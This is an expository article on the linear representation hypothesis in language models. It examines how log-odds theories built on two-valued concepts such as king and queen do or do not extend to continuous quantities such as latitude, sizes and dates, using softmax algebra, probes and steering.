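# Continuous quantities and the two-valued concepts assumed by log-odds theories of linear representation

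## Language model representations, log-odds and kinds of quantity

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that a language model represents a concept, such as the gender of a person or the language of a text, as a direction in a high-dimensional space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2013 finding by Mikolov and colleagues about word vectors, the lists of numbers that a neural network learns for individual words. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". The difference between a male word and its female counterpart seemed to be the same whichever pair one chose.

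The phrase has since spread quickly. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used it in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. The oldest paper they found, from 1976, is from cognitive science and concerns numbers. Its hypothesis was that people hold numerical samples in mind along an imaginary number line. The modern version started with two-valued concepts, such as male and female. So did the theories of why language models should contain directions for such concepts, which work with ratios of probabilities. But texts are also full of latitudes, dates, sizes and counts, and a simple linear regression can recover several of these from a model's internal numbers. It is far from obvious that theories built on two-valued concepts cover these quantities.

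### From a text to a vector

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) describes them roughly as follows. The model first looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in the text. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model). Each layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result back to them, so the vector at any point is the sum of its starting value and everything the layers so far have added. One part of each layer, the attention mechanism, moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. After the model has processed "The ruler of a kingdom is a", the vector at the last "a" can therefore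 hold information about rulers and kingdoms.

That vector is the model's representation of the text at that layer, also called a "context vector", "embedding" or "activation". We can picture it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. The number of dimensions ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for maps and dates in Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta that use between 4,096 and 8,192 dimensions.

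### Softmax and the log-odds of two tokens

Only the last layer's representation enters the prediction directly. The model has a second set of vectors, one for each token in its vocabulary, and these are the unembedding vectors. To score a possible next token, the model multiplies the representation by that token's unembedding vector, number by number, and adds up the products. The sum is the inner product of the two vectors, and the score is the token's logit. The softmax formula then turns scores into probabilities: raise *e* to the power of each score, and divide by the total over all tokens so that the results add up to 1. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write λ(x) for the final-layer representation of a text x and γ(y) for the unembedding vector of a token y, which gives

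P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)),

where the sum runs over every token y′ in the vocabulary.

The denominator is a nuisance, since it involves the whole vocabulary. But it is the same for every token, so it cancels when one divides one token's probability by another's. Taking the logarithm of that ratio leaves

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·γ(queen) − λ(x)·γ(king) = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)).

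The left side is the log-odds of "queen" against "king", which is zero when the two are equally likely. If "queen" has a score of 5 and "king" has a score of 3, the log-odds is 2, and "queen" is *e*², or about 7.4, times as likely as "king", whatever scores the other tokens have. The vector in the last bracket on the right does not depend on the text, so the log-odds of two tokens is a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation, with fixed weights.

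This is true of any two tokens, including "queen" and "gravel", and it was true before training, when the model's weights were random. The algebra alone is therefore no evidence that a model represents gender. A counterfactual pair is two words or texts that differ only in the value of one concept. The substantive claim is that γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and the differences for other male–female counterfactual pairs all point the same way. If they do, one direction gives the male–female log-odds for every pair, up to a scale factor for each, as Park and colleagues prove. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, argue that training itself tends to align these differences.

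The formula covers only the last layer, so the algebra guarantees nothing about earlier ones. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments often find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers, where the representation still has to pass through further layers before it is multiplied by an unembedding vector.

### Reading a representation and changing it

A linear probe is a small model that a researcher fits to a language model's representations without changing the language model. For a concept W with the values 0 and 1, the usual choice is logistic regression, which Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, write as P(W = 1 | λ) = σ(β·λ + b). Here σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the researcher fits the weights β and the constant b to labelled examples. Equivalently, the log-odds of the concept equal β·λ + b. This is nearly the same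 as the expression for two tokens, with β, which is learned from the researcher's labels, in place of γ(queen) − γ(king), which comes from the model.

For a number such as a latitude, the probe is a linear regression. It predicts the value as w·λ + b and picks w and b to make the squared errors small, usually with a penalty on large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights can otherwise memorise its examples. The standard measure of success is R², the share of the variation in the quantity that the regression accounts for:

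R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean).

Perfect predictions score 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. Modell (2026) notes in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* that predictions score below 0 when they are worse than always guessing the mean. The scores that matter are those on examples the probe did not see during fitting.

When such a probe succeeds, the quantity is linearly decodable, meaning that some fixed weighted sum of the representation's coordinates recovers it. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) stress in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. Linear decodability also does not imply a straight-line encoding, in which equal changes in the quantity move the representation by equal steps in one direction. Similarly,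 a vertical ruler gives the exact height of someone climbing a spiral staircase, even though their path turns all the way up.

To see the shape of such a path, researchers often use principal components, the perpendicular directions in which a set of points varies most, ordered from most variation to least. They can then plot the points along the first two or three. The plot depends on the units, because rescaling one coordinate can change which direction comes first.

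A sparse autoencoder is a small network that, unlike a probe, needs no labels. It learns a dictionary of directions, called features, typically many more than the space has dimensions, and rebuilds each representation as a sum of a few of them. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises feature activation, so any one feature is off for most texts. In the standard design, activations are never negative, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. The best-known example is a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Increasing its activation made the model write about the bridge.

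That last experiment is an example of steering, which means changing a model's output by altering its representation during a run, often by adding a fixed vector. The vector may come from a probe or from the average difference between two sets of texts. Ferrando and colleagues review a result in which subtracting a multiple of a single direction was enough to make a model write text of the opposite sentiment.

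A probe uses its weights to measure a representation, whereas a steering vector is added to a representation to shift it. The weights and the vector are both lists with one number per dimension, but Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* why using one as the other is risky. Suppose an engineer rewrites a model so that one coordinate of its representation is twice as large, and adjusts the later layers to halve it before use. The model behaves exactly as before. But to have its old effect, a steering vector now needs twice its old entry in that coordinate, whereas a probe needs half its old weight. Converting between the two requires first choosing how to measure lengths and angles in the space.

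### Kinds of variable

Researchers have used all these tools to study kinds of variable that differ greatly in how their values relate to one another.

| Kind | Example | Values | How the values relate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-valued | Gender, in "king" and "queen" | Male, female | Each is the other's opposite |
| Unordered | Language of a text | English, French, Russian | They differ, and none lies between two others |
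| Ordered | Clothing size | Small, medium, large | They have an order but no fixed spacing |
| Continuous | Latitude | Any number from −90 to 90 | They have an order and distances |
| Periodic | Month | January to December | Their order returns to its start |

A two-valued concept suits a direction well, because one vector leads from the first value to the second and its negative leads back. Languages are harder to fit. Park and colleagues treat English and French as a two-valued concept by leaving out other languages, and they note that English–French and English–Russian cannot vary independently, since a text in French is not in Russian. Some concepts have no natural contrast at all. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether a text is about an animal.

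Sizes have an order but no fixed spacing. Medium lies between small and large, but not necessarily halfway, so a model could space the sizes in many ways and still keep them in order. Latitude also has fixed intervals, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 40 to 50, and a straight-line encoding would keep the two steps equal. A straight line can't represent the cycle of months because it never returns to January. Modell expresses such differences by giving each concept its own shape: time is a line, space is a plane or a sphere, and colour, in one common description, is a cylinder. The same words can involve more than one kind of quantity. For example, "May 1969" contains both a month that recurs every year and a date that occurs only once.

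### King, queen and the latitude of Paris

Jiang and colleagues illustrate their theory with the text "The ruler of a kingdom is a". The text determines that the next word is about royalty but not its gender, which they code as 0 for "king" and 1 for "queen". This example meets all the requirements of the log-odds algebra, because the two words differ by one contrast, either can be the next token, and training pushes the model to get the ratio of their probabilities right.

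The latitude of Paris, about 48.9 degrees north, has no opposite. Changing its sign gives 48.9 degrees south, but a town at that latitude is not related to Paris as queen is to king. A smaller change doesn't give a counterfactual pair either, because Amiens, about one degree further north, also differs from Paris in size, fame and nearly everything else. The latitude is also rarely the next token. After "Paris", a text usually continues with a comma or a verb, and if it does state the latitude, it needs several tokens to do so.

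Gurnee and Tegmark nonetheless used linear regression to recover latitudes from place names alone, and adding a prompt that asked for the coordinates made little or no difference. They noted that earlier evidence for linear representation was "almost always for binary or categorical features". So either some further argument extends the log-odds theories from pairs like king and queen to continuous quantities like latitude, or latitude can be read out linearly for another reason.

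The answer matters in practice because many tools for inspecting and controlling language models rely on the assumption that concepts are represented as directions. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, list probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders among the approaches behind most current interpretability tools. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how Google uses probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes add little computation because the model already computes the representations, but probes trained on short texts failed on long ones. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic wants more monitoring of internal activations as its models solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. Many of the properties a monitor might look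 for, such as how dangerous a request is or how confident the model is in an answer, vary by degree.

On a common reading of the linear representation hypothesis, which Chris Olah of Anthropic set out in 2024, the stronger a feature is, the longer the vector along its direction. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) challenges this reading with a single steering vector trained to produce four different behaviours at four different lengths. Lengthening that vector changes what the model does, whereas on Olah's account it should only change how strongly the model does it. Because Hewitt built the vector for this purpose, the experiment does not show how often ordinary steering vectors behave this way, but it does show that we cannot assume lengthening a vector only strengthens the same behaviour.

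## Where the log-odds theorems assume two values

The log-odds of any two tokens is a weighted sum of the representation's coordinates, but that does not explain why γ(queen) − γ(king) should be parallel to γ(woman) − γ(man). Jiang and colleagues try to explain this by describing a hypothetical process that produces text and proving what a model with a softmax output learns from it. The process has to be far simpler than real language for such proofs to be possible. Its assumptions fit gender much better than a year or a latitude.

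### Texts that can only rule tokens out

In this process, a meaning is a list of m concepts, each with the value 0 or 1. One concept might stand for royalty and another for gender. The concepts may depend on one another.

Even clothing sizes don't match two-valued concepts well. Three sizes need two concepts, which have four combinations, so one combination has no meaning. Latitudes in whole degrees have 181 values and need eight concepts, which leaves 75 combinations unused. The choice of code is also arbitrary. If the concepts are the binary digits of a year, 1919 and 1920 differ in eight of the eleven concepts, while 1920 and 1984 differ in only one.

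Jiang and colleagues also assume that every combination of concept values has its own token, so the value of every concept can be read from the token. They do this for simplicity, because it guarantees pairs of tokens that differ in a single concept. The assumption would limit Llama-2, which has 32,000 tokens, to 14 concepts, since 15 would require 32,768 tokens. They accept that real vocabularies have gaps, and their simulations gave much the same results when some combinations were missing. The assumption is also a problem for quantities, because a latitude can seldom be read from the token after "Paris".

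Their last premise concerns texts. A text fixes some concepts and leaves the others completely open, and only the fixed ones affect the next token. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty and leaves gender open. This is more restrictive than it looks. Suppose that every year is a single token, and that a text x leaves both 1905 and 1955 possible. Then the premises imply

P(1905 | x) / P(1955 | x) = p(1905) / p(1955),

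where the right side compares how common the two years are overall. The text does not appear there. It can rule tokens out, but it cannot change the relative odds of those that remain.

So no text in this process can mean "around 1900". In real language, "An early photograph of a motor car, taken in" makes 1905 far more likely than 1955 without excluding 1955. A threshold code, with concepts such as "after 1890" and "after 1910", would allow a text to mean "from 1891 to 1910", but it would exclude every year outside that range and leave the relative odds of the years inside it unchanged. The same restriction applies to gender, since a mention of a long dress could not raise the odds of "queen" over "king" without excluding "king". But many texts do settle a person's gender, whereas much of what texts imply about dates and places is approximate. Real models don't have this restriction, because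 λ(x)·(γ(1905) − γ(1955)) can be any number.

### Why matching log-odds makes the differences parallel

The first of their two explanations needs only a few lines of algebra. Take gender, and consider all the texts d that leave it open. Suppose the model has learned that in each of these texts the log-odds of the female token against its male counterpart is the same number a, whatever the other concepts are. This holds if the concepts are independent, in which case a is the logarithm of how common "female" is relative to "male". Then

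λ(d)·(γ(queen) − γ(king)) = a = λ(d)·(γ(woman) − γ(man)).

The two difference vectors have the same inner product with every λ(d), and therefore with every weighted sum of the λ(d). These weighted sums form a space. Projecting both difference vectors onto it and subtracting one projection from the other gives a vector that is in the space and perpendicular to everything in it. Only the zero vector is both, so the projections are equal. The same argument applies to every other male–female pair.

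The theorem states only that the projected differences are parallel, but its proof shows that they are equal. The projection discards the part of each difference that has an effect only in texts that settle the gender. If the male and female values are equally common, a and the projections are all zero, so the theorem no longer identifies a direction.

The same algebra works for a concept with three values. Suppose 20% of sizes are small, 50% medium and 30% large. In a text that leaves the size open, the log-odds of medium against small is ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92, and the log-odds of large against small is ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41. The projected differences are again parallel, with lengths in the ratio of 0.92 to 0.41. The three sizes therefore lie on a line, but in the order small, large, medium, because their positions depend on how common the sizes are and not on how big they are.

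Representing the sizes with several two-valued concepts also causes a problem with independence, because the concepts depend on each other if some combination of their values never occurs. Jiang and colleagues prove a weaker theorem for dependent concepts. If a concept depends directly on n others, its projected differences lie in a space of at most 2ⁿ dimensions, which means at most two dimensions when it depends on one other concept and eight when it depends on three. They mention that experiments had already found several directions for truthfulness.

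### Gradient descent on a hidden two-class problem

Jiang and colleagues think that requiring log-odds to match in every text is too strict. In their simulations, parallel differences appeared even when they chose the probabilities and dependencies at random. Their second explanation therefore starts from the texts that determine a concept's value.

Once a text has fixed the gender as male, "queen" should have a probability of zero. A softmax never produces an exact zero, so training keeps pushing the score of "queen" further below that of "king". Write v for γ(queen) − γ(king), λ_F for the representation of a text that fixes only "female", and λ_M for one that fixes only "male". Jiang and colleagues isolate this part of training as the loss

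exp(−v·λ_F) + exp(v·λ_M).

The loss shrinks as v·λ_F rises and v·λ_M falls. In effect, v is a linear classifier that has to put λ_F on its positive side and λ_M on its negative side. According to an earlier result by Soudry and colleagues, gradient descent on such a loss makes v grow without bound, while its direction converges to the one that separates the two classes by the widest margin. The difference γ(woman) − γ(man) is trained on the same two texts with the same loss, so it converges to the same direction.

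This theorem assumes that the text representations are fixed. A further theorem shows that if they are trained too, λ_F − λ_M also lines up with v, provided that all the vectors start out perpendicular and equally long. This alignment would explain why the same direction can be used both to read a concept and to change it.

Three sizes give two such problems, one for each pair of neighbouring sizes. The difference γ(medium) − γ(small) has to separate texts about small things from texts about medium ones, and γ(large) − γ(medium) has to separate medium from large. The two problems have different classes, so their best directions can differ. The theorem makes each step parallel across words, but it does not relate one step to the next.

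The argument also requires some probabilities to be zero. If the token after a text is 1900 with probability 5% and 1901 with probability 4%, the correct log-odds is 0.22, and pushing the two scores further apart would not lower the training loss.

To test the theory, Jiang and colleagues trained small models on random networks of three to seven two-valued concepts. They measured alignment by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel vectors and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was between 0.97 and 1.00 among the unembedding differences for one concept, and between 0.97 and 0.99 when these were compared with the corresponding text differences. The directions of different concepts were nearly perpendicular, even when the concepts depended on each other. If that also holds when a model represents a quantity with several concepts, the quantity's path would turn by nearly 90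 degrees whenever a different concept changed.

In Llama-2, differences for the same concept were more aligned than differences for separate concepts, which were nearly perpendicular. Jiang and colleagues also compared passages from books with their translations. The average difference between French and Spanish passages was more aligned with the French–Spanish difference between words than with unrelated concepts. But the similarities were well below those in the simulations, possibly because abstract concepts need more than one dimension. These results support the theory reasonably well where its premises roughly hold, but none of the experiments used a quantity with intermediate values.

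### Counterfactual pairs and the causal inner product

Without assuming a model of how text is generated, Park and colleagues (2023) start from three things researchers had meant by linear representation: the differences between counterfactual pairs share a direction, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a steering vector can change it. They prove that all three agree, given the right way to measure angles.

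"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" defines a concept as anything that can change while everything else stays the same, and assumes that the output word reveals its value. A concept W has a direction γ̄_W in the space of unembedding vectors if the difference within every counterfactual pair, meaning two words that differ only in W, is a positive multiple of γ̄_W. It also has a steering direction λ̄_W. If W is the change from male to female, λ̄_W leads from the representation of "He is the monarch of England," to that of "She is the monarch of England,". Adding λ̄_W should make "queen" more likely relative to "king" but leave the odds of "king" against the French "roi" unchanged. This requires λ̄_W·γ̄_W to be positive and λ̄_W·γ̄_Z to be zero for every concept Z that can vary independently of W.

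The softmax does not determine the angle between two word vectors, because rescaling the coordinates can change the angle and leave every prediction unchanged. Park and colleagues therefore choose the angles themselves. Their causal inner product, ⟨u, v⟩ = u·Mv, uses a matrix M that makes concepts perpendicular whenever they can vary freely of each other. The vector Mγ̄_W then has a positive inner product with γ̄_W and a zero inner product with γ̄_Z for every concept Z that can vary freely of W. The steering direction λ̄_W has the same properties. If there are enough such concepts to span the rest of the space, only one direction has these properties, so Mγ̄_W and λ̄_W are the same up to scale. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 has 4,096 dimensions, so meeting this condition takes 4,095 other concepts.

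Nobody has a list of 4,095 such concepts, so Park and colleagues estimate M from the spread of the unembedding vectors across the vocabulary. They assume that knowing a random word's value on one concept, such as its language, gives no information about its value on another, such as its gender. With this estimate, 26 of the 27 concepts they tried in Llama-2 had pairs that clearly shared a direction. The exception was the relation of a thing to its part, as in "bus" and "seats". As they added more of the male-to-female vector after "Long live the", "queen" overtook "king" as the most likely next word.

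For a quantity, the natural counterfactual pairs would be neighbours, such as "three" and "four", then "four" and "five". But "four" has the value 1 in the first pair and 0 in the second, although a word is supposed to reveal a single value. So "one more" is not a concept in this sense, and each step has to be a separate concept. A more basic problem is that a number split into several tokens has no unembedding vector, just as "princess" has none in Llama-2, which splits it into "prin" and "cess".

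The causal inner product also does not determine the angle between the steps small–medium and medium–large, because these contrasts share a value and cannot vary independently. In the experiments, for example, the English–French direction had a large causal inner product with French–German and French–Spanish, which share French, but was nearly perpendicular to German–Spanish.

Assuming that all the steps share a direction would still leave the spacing between values undetermined, because the definition accepts any positive multiple. A middle value on such a line could also never be the most likely next token.

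Several of the 27 concepts come from graded scales, which Park and colleagues cut in two. They pair "bad" with "worse" for one concept and with "worst" for another, although "worse" lies between the other two. Another concept pairs common words with rarer synonyms, such as "bad" and "terrible". Word frequency is a number, but the pairs record only which word is rarer. A shared direction in such cases shows that the model separates one end of a scale from the other, but not where it places the values in between.

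### Three sizes at the corners of a triangle

In their later paper on categories, Park and colleagues remove the need for opposites by considering attributes that a word either has or lacks, such as being an animal. A vector represents this attribute if adding it makes the next word more likely to be an animal without changing the odds of "dog" against "cat". Every animal word must then have the same inner product with the vector, because if "dog" had a larger one than "cat", adding the vector would change those odds. With a suitable choice of origin, every word that is not an animal has an inner product of zero.

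"The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models" reports a test of its theory on Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google, using 593 noun categories from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into nested groups. The researchers estimated each category's vector from 70% of its words. The theory predicts a value of 1 for members of the category and 0 for other words, and the held-out members had values near 1 and random words near 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the values for held-out members dropped to about 0, so the category vectors depend on meaning. But these vectors represent all-or-nothing attributes, and under the exact theorem "large" and "enormous" would have the same value for largeness.

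A concept with k values then has k such vectors. Park and colleagues prove that these form the corners of a simplex, which is a triangle for three points and a tetrahedron for four. The proof assumes, roughly, that the model can give the k values any set of probabilities. The vectors form a simplex because k probabilities have k − 1 log-odds that can vary independently, which takes k − 1 independent directions.

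Small, medium and large therefore become the corners of a triangle, where no corner lies between the other two. The theorem would still hold if the labels "medium" and "large" were swapped. It also rules out a straight-line encoding, since the three corners never lie on one line. Treating "over 10" and "over 20" as nested attributes, like animal and mammal, does not produce a straight line either, because another theorem puts a right angle between successive steps.

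A linear probe would still succeed. Suppose small is (1, 0, 0), medium is (0, 1, 0) and large is (0, 0, 1). The weights 1, 2 and 3 recover the sizes perfectly, but the weights 2, 1 and 3 recover the meaningless order medium, small, large equally well. In general, some weighted sum will match any numbers assigned to the corners of a simplex. A probe that has seen every value can therefore decode the sizes exactly even if the representation has no order. Withholding a value at the end of the scale is a more revealing test. If a probe with an intercept learns only that small is 1 and medium is 2, the smallest weights that fit give 1.5 for large.

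Other theoretical work also suggests simplices. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reviews work on networks that sort inputs into categories, where the final-layer representations of the categories move towards the corners of a simplex during training. Later work extended this result to language models. However, the measured shapes are weaker evidence than they seem. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critical post on the LessWrong forum, reports that the same polytopes and right angles appear almost everywhere, including where the theory gives no reason to expect them. This is not very surprising, because random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and a few of them form a nearly regular simplex whatever their meaning.

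### Log-posteriors for concepts with many values

*I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) presents a more flexible theory. Its concepts can have any finite number of values, and neither the text nor the next token has to reveal them exactly. Its result concerns the posterior p(c | x), the probability of each possible combination c of concept values given the text x.

The derivation compares two ways of writing the log-odds of a token y against a reference token y₀. One is the softmax expression. The other follows from Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of a token to the probabilities of the concepts behind it. If the text and the next token together nearly determine the concepts, then under some further conditions

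λ(x)·(γ(y) − γ(y₀)) ≈ Σᵢ [p(cᵢ | y) − p(cᵢ | y₀)] log p(cᵢ | x) + constant,

where the sum runs over all combinations of concept values. Each token gives one such equation. With as many independent equations as the representation has dimensions, one can solve for the representation:

λ(x) ≈ A·[log p(c₁ | x), log p(c₂ | x), …] + b.

Because the matrix A and the vector b are the same for every text, the representation is a fixed linear function of the log-posteriors. One of the further conditions is that different tokens imply similar distributions over the concepts, which Liu and colleagues admit is hard to verify.

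Here a text can at last mean "around 1900", by giving most of the probability to 1900 and its neighbours. But the years enter as an unordered list of possibilities. With size as the only concept, the formula becomes

λ(x) ≈ a_S log p(small | x) + a_M log p(medium | x) + a_L log p(large | x) + b,

where a_S, a_M and a_L are the three columns of A. Nothing in the theorem requires a_M to lie between the other two, and it remains true if one shuffles the names of the sizes.

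Suppose three texts each make a different size 98% likely and the other two sizes 1% likely each. Their lists of log-posteriors are the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of about 6.5, so medium is as far from small as large is. A step from small to medium lowers the entry for small and raises the one for medium, while a step from medium to large lowers the entry for medium and raises the one for large. The two steps are therefore not parallel unless A happens to flatten the triangle into a line.

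Now suppose that texts are more often ambiguous between neighbouring sizes than between small and large. The text about something small gives 90% to small, 9% to medium and 1% to large. The text about something large reverses these percentages, and the text about something medium gives 90% to medium and 5% to each end. The distance from small to medium falls to 4.0, while small and large are still 6.4 apart. Medium is now closer to the middle, though still off the line between the ends. The result looks much more like a scale, but its order comes from the percentages, which reflect what texts imply about sizes. The theorem would also allow any other percentages.

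For two-valued concepts, Liu and colleagues recover the familiar result that the difference between two texts that differ in one concept reduces to a single direction, provided that each text leaves almost no doubt about its concepts. They checked this with the 27 two-valued concepts that Park and colleagues had used. In Llama-2 and in Pythia, a family of open research models, a classifier for one concept mostly responded only to that concept's direction. Their simulated concepts also had two values, so although the theorem allows many values, their main experiments don't test that part of it. Like the other theories, the theorem covers only the final layer.

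### Two values as a simplification

The restriction persists in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), which gives its formal definition for two-valued attributes. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) criticises the 2023 method of Park and colleagues for requiring two-valued concepts whose values are single tokens. Its example is truthfulness, which matches no particular pair of tokens. But truthfulness still has an opposite, so the example challenges the single-token requirement and not the restriction to two values. In their survey, Lee and colleagues note that counterfactual pairs don't extend naturally to some features that researchers study, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

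A good reply to these objections is that the two values were only a simplification. Park and colleagues wrote in 2023 that they restricted themselves to binary concepts "for simplicity of exposition". Their general definition of a concept, a hidden variable that depends on the text and affects the output, also allows continuous quantities such as latitude. Yao and colleagues describe the linear representation hypothesis as a family of hypotheses, so a theorem about one of them need not apply to the others.

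Theories with continuous hidden variables also exist. Jiang and colleagues mention an older account of word vectors by Arora and colleagues, in which a hidden vector drifts gradually as the text goes on. Liu and colleagues cite work by Rajendran and colleagues that treats both the concepts and the text as continuous, but they reject that approach because text consists of separate tokens. This objection is fair for continuous text but weaker for continuous concepts, since separate tokens can describe a latitude.

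The theorists intended the two values as a simplification, and nobody has claimed that latitude has only two. The simplification is harmless only if the argument still works without it, and only part of the argument does. The log-odds of any two values is still a weighted sum, and with enough contexts that settle the value, each step from one value to the next can still be parallel across different words. But the two-valued proofs don't cover how one step relates to the next, because a two-valued concept has only one step.

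## What log-odds imply for an ordered scale

The proofs for two-valued concepts don't establish how the step from 3 to 4 relates to the step from 4 to 5. The derivations below relate these steps using only the softmax formula and an assumed shape for the model's probability distribution over the numbers. Different shapes lead to very different geometry. None of the theorists work this case out, so the derivations have no published source.

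### Bell-shaped predictions

Take a model with one token for every whole number, and a text that implies a number of about m, give or take s. If the predictions follow a normal distribution with mean m and spread s, the probability of k is proportional to exp(−(k − m)²/2s²), and

log [P(k | x) / P(j | x)] = (k − j)(m − (k + j)/2) / s².

If a model's predictions over numbers follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation 100, the log-odds of 600 against 400 rises linearly from −4 at m = 300 to +4 at m = 700. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) shows that Llama-3.2, which has a token for each number from 0 to 999, can make predictions like these. After it reads about 100 numbers drawn from a normal distribution, its predictions come close to that distribution.

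Multiplying out the formula separates the text from the tokens:

log-odds = (m/s²)·(k − j) + (−1/2s²)·(k² − j²).

This is an inner product in two dimensions. The text supplies the coordinates m/s² and −1/(2s²), and the token for k supplies k and k². However many dimensions the model has, the part of the representation that affects the odds among numbers lies in a plane. If every text has the same spread, only m/s² changes, in proportion to m, so this part of the representation moves along a straight line by equal steps for equal changes in m. For bell-shaped predictions with a fixed spread, the log-odds algebra therefore gives a straight-line encoding, at least at the final layer. The algebra allows the rest of the representation to curve in any way that doesn't change the odds among numbers.

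The tokens lie along a parabola, because their second coordinate is the square of the first. This allows a middle value to be the most likely next token, which is impossible when the tokens lie on a straight line. For example, if small, medium and large have the values 1, 2 and 3, a text with m = 2 and s = 1 gives them scores of 1.5, 2 and 1.5, so medium is the most likely.

The spread causes more trouble. With s = 200 instead of 100, the log-odds of 600 against 400 runs only from −1 to +1 over the same range of m. A probe could estimate m as 500 plus 50 times this log-odds, which is exact for every text with a spread of 100. For a vaguer text with m = 700 and s = 200, it would give 550. The mean is the ratio of the two coordinates, up to a constant, and no fixed weighted sum of them can compute that ratio. A probe for a quantity could therefore fail on texts that leave the quantity less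 certain than the training examples did, even if the model's own predictions are good.

Some evidence suggests that uncertainty has its own coordinate. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment in which Llama 3.1 70B added a number of days to a weekday. Larger numbers made the model less certain of the answer. The average representations for each range of numbers formed a circle of weekdays, and the circles for successive ranges stacked into a curved cylinder. This is only a rough parallel to the formula, because weekdays are periodic and the experiment used layer 70 rather than the final layer.

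A text's uncertainty may also depend on the quantity. A text that implies about 100 might leave a spread of 10, while one that implies about 1,000 leaves a spread of 100. If s is always a tenth of m, the first coordinate is 100/m and the second is −50/m². The path is then a parabola, and its steps shrink as the numbers grow. The same kind of uncertainty could instead produce predictions that are bell-shaped in the logarithm of the number. In that case the tokens have the coordinates log k and (log k)², and the representation moves along a straight line by equal steps for equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 100 to 200. The log-odds algebra is compatible with either scale, and which one results depends on how the uncertainty in texts varies with size.

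### What lies halfway between 300 and 700

Researchers can test the formula by steering. The final-layer vectors of a text with m = 300 and a text with m = 700, both with a spread of 100, have first coordinates of 0.03 and 0.07 and equal second coordinates. Their average has a first coordinate of 0.05, the value for m = 500. Averaging should therefore give exactly a bell-shaped prediction around 500 with the same spread of 100.

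Averaging the two sets of probabilities instead would leave one hump at 300 and another at 700. In their 2026 paper on the geometry of softmax, Park and colleagues prove that, in general, averaging two final-layer vectors favours outputs that both texts allow, while averaging the probabilities keeps the outputs of either text. When they averaged the vectors of a text that led to "Paris" and one that led to "Berlin", both cities lost probability to words that could follow either text, such as "the" and "called". In a model that matches images to captions, the midpoint between "a black dog" and "a white dog" favoured a picture of a black-and-white dog. Numbers near 500 are favoured for the same reason, since they are not too improbable in either text.

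At the midpoint, a steered model could also become more likely to write something other than a number, even though the odds among the numbers are exactly as intended. For each token, averaging the vectors multiplies its two probabilities and takes the square root, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Before rescaling, the combined probability of the numbers falls to *e*⁻², or about 14%, of its original value, because the humps at 300 and 700 overlap so little, while the probability of words that are equally likely in both texts doesn't change. If such words had a combined probability of 1% in each text, they would have about 7% at the midpoint after rescaling.

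If the spreads differ, the text with the smaller spread gets more weight in the average. Averaging the vector for m = 300 and s = 100 with the vector for m = 700 and s = 200 gives a mean of 380 and a spread of about 126. An engineer who wanted a mean of 500 would have to move much more than halfway from the first vector to the second.

These results hold for the vector that the model multiplies by the unembedding vectors. Many models, including Llama-3.2, rescale the last layer's output before this multiplication. The results are not guaranteed for averages taken before the rescaling, let alone in an earlier layer. They are therefore compatible with the experiment by Sarfati and colleagues, in which steering Llama-3.2 along a straight path to 500 widened the spread.

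### Predictions with heavier tails

The straight line depends heavily on the bell shape. A double-exponential distribution also has a single peak, but its probabilities fall by a constant factor for each unit of distance from the peak, so that P(k | x) is proportional to exp(−|k − m|/b). With b = 50, the probability halves about every 35 units. The log-odds is then

log [P(k | x) / P(j | x)] = (|j − m| − |k − m|) / b.

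The log-odds of 600 against 400 is −4 for every m up to 400, rises to +4 as m goes from 400 to 600, and then stays there. Raising m beyond 600 makes both numbers less likely by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The log-odds therefore differs between m = 450 and m = 550, but not between m = 700 and m = 900.

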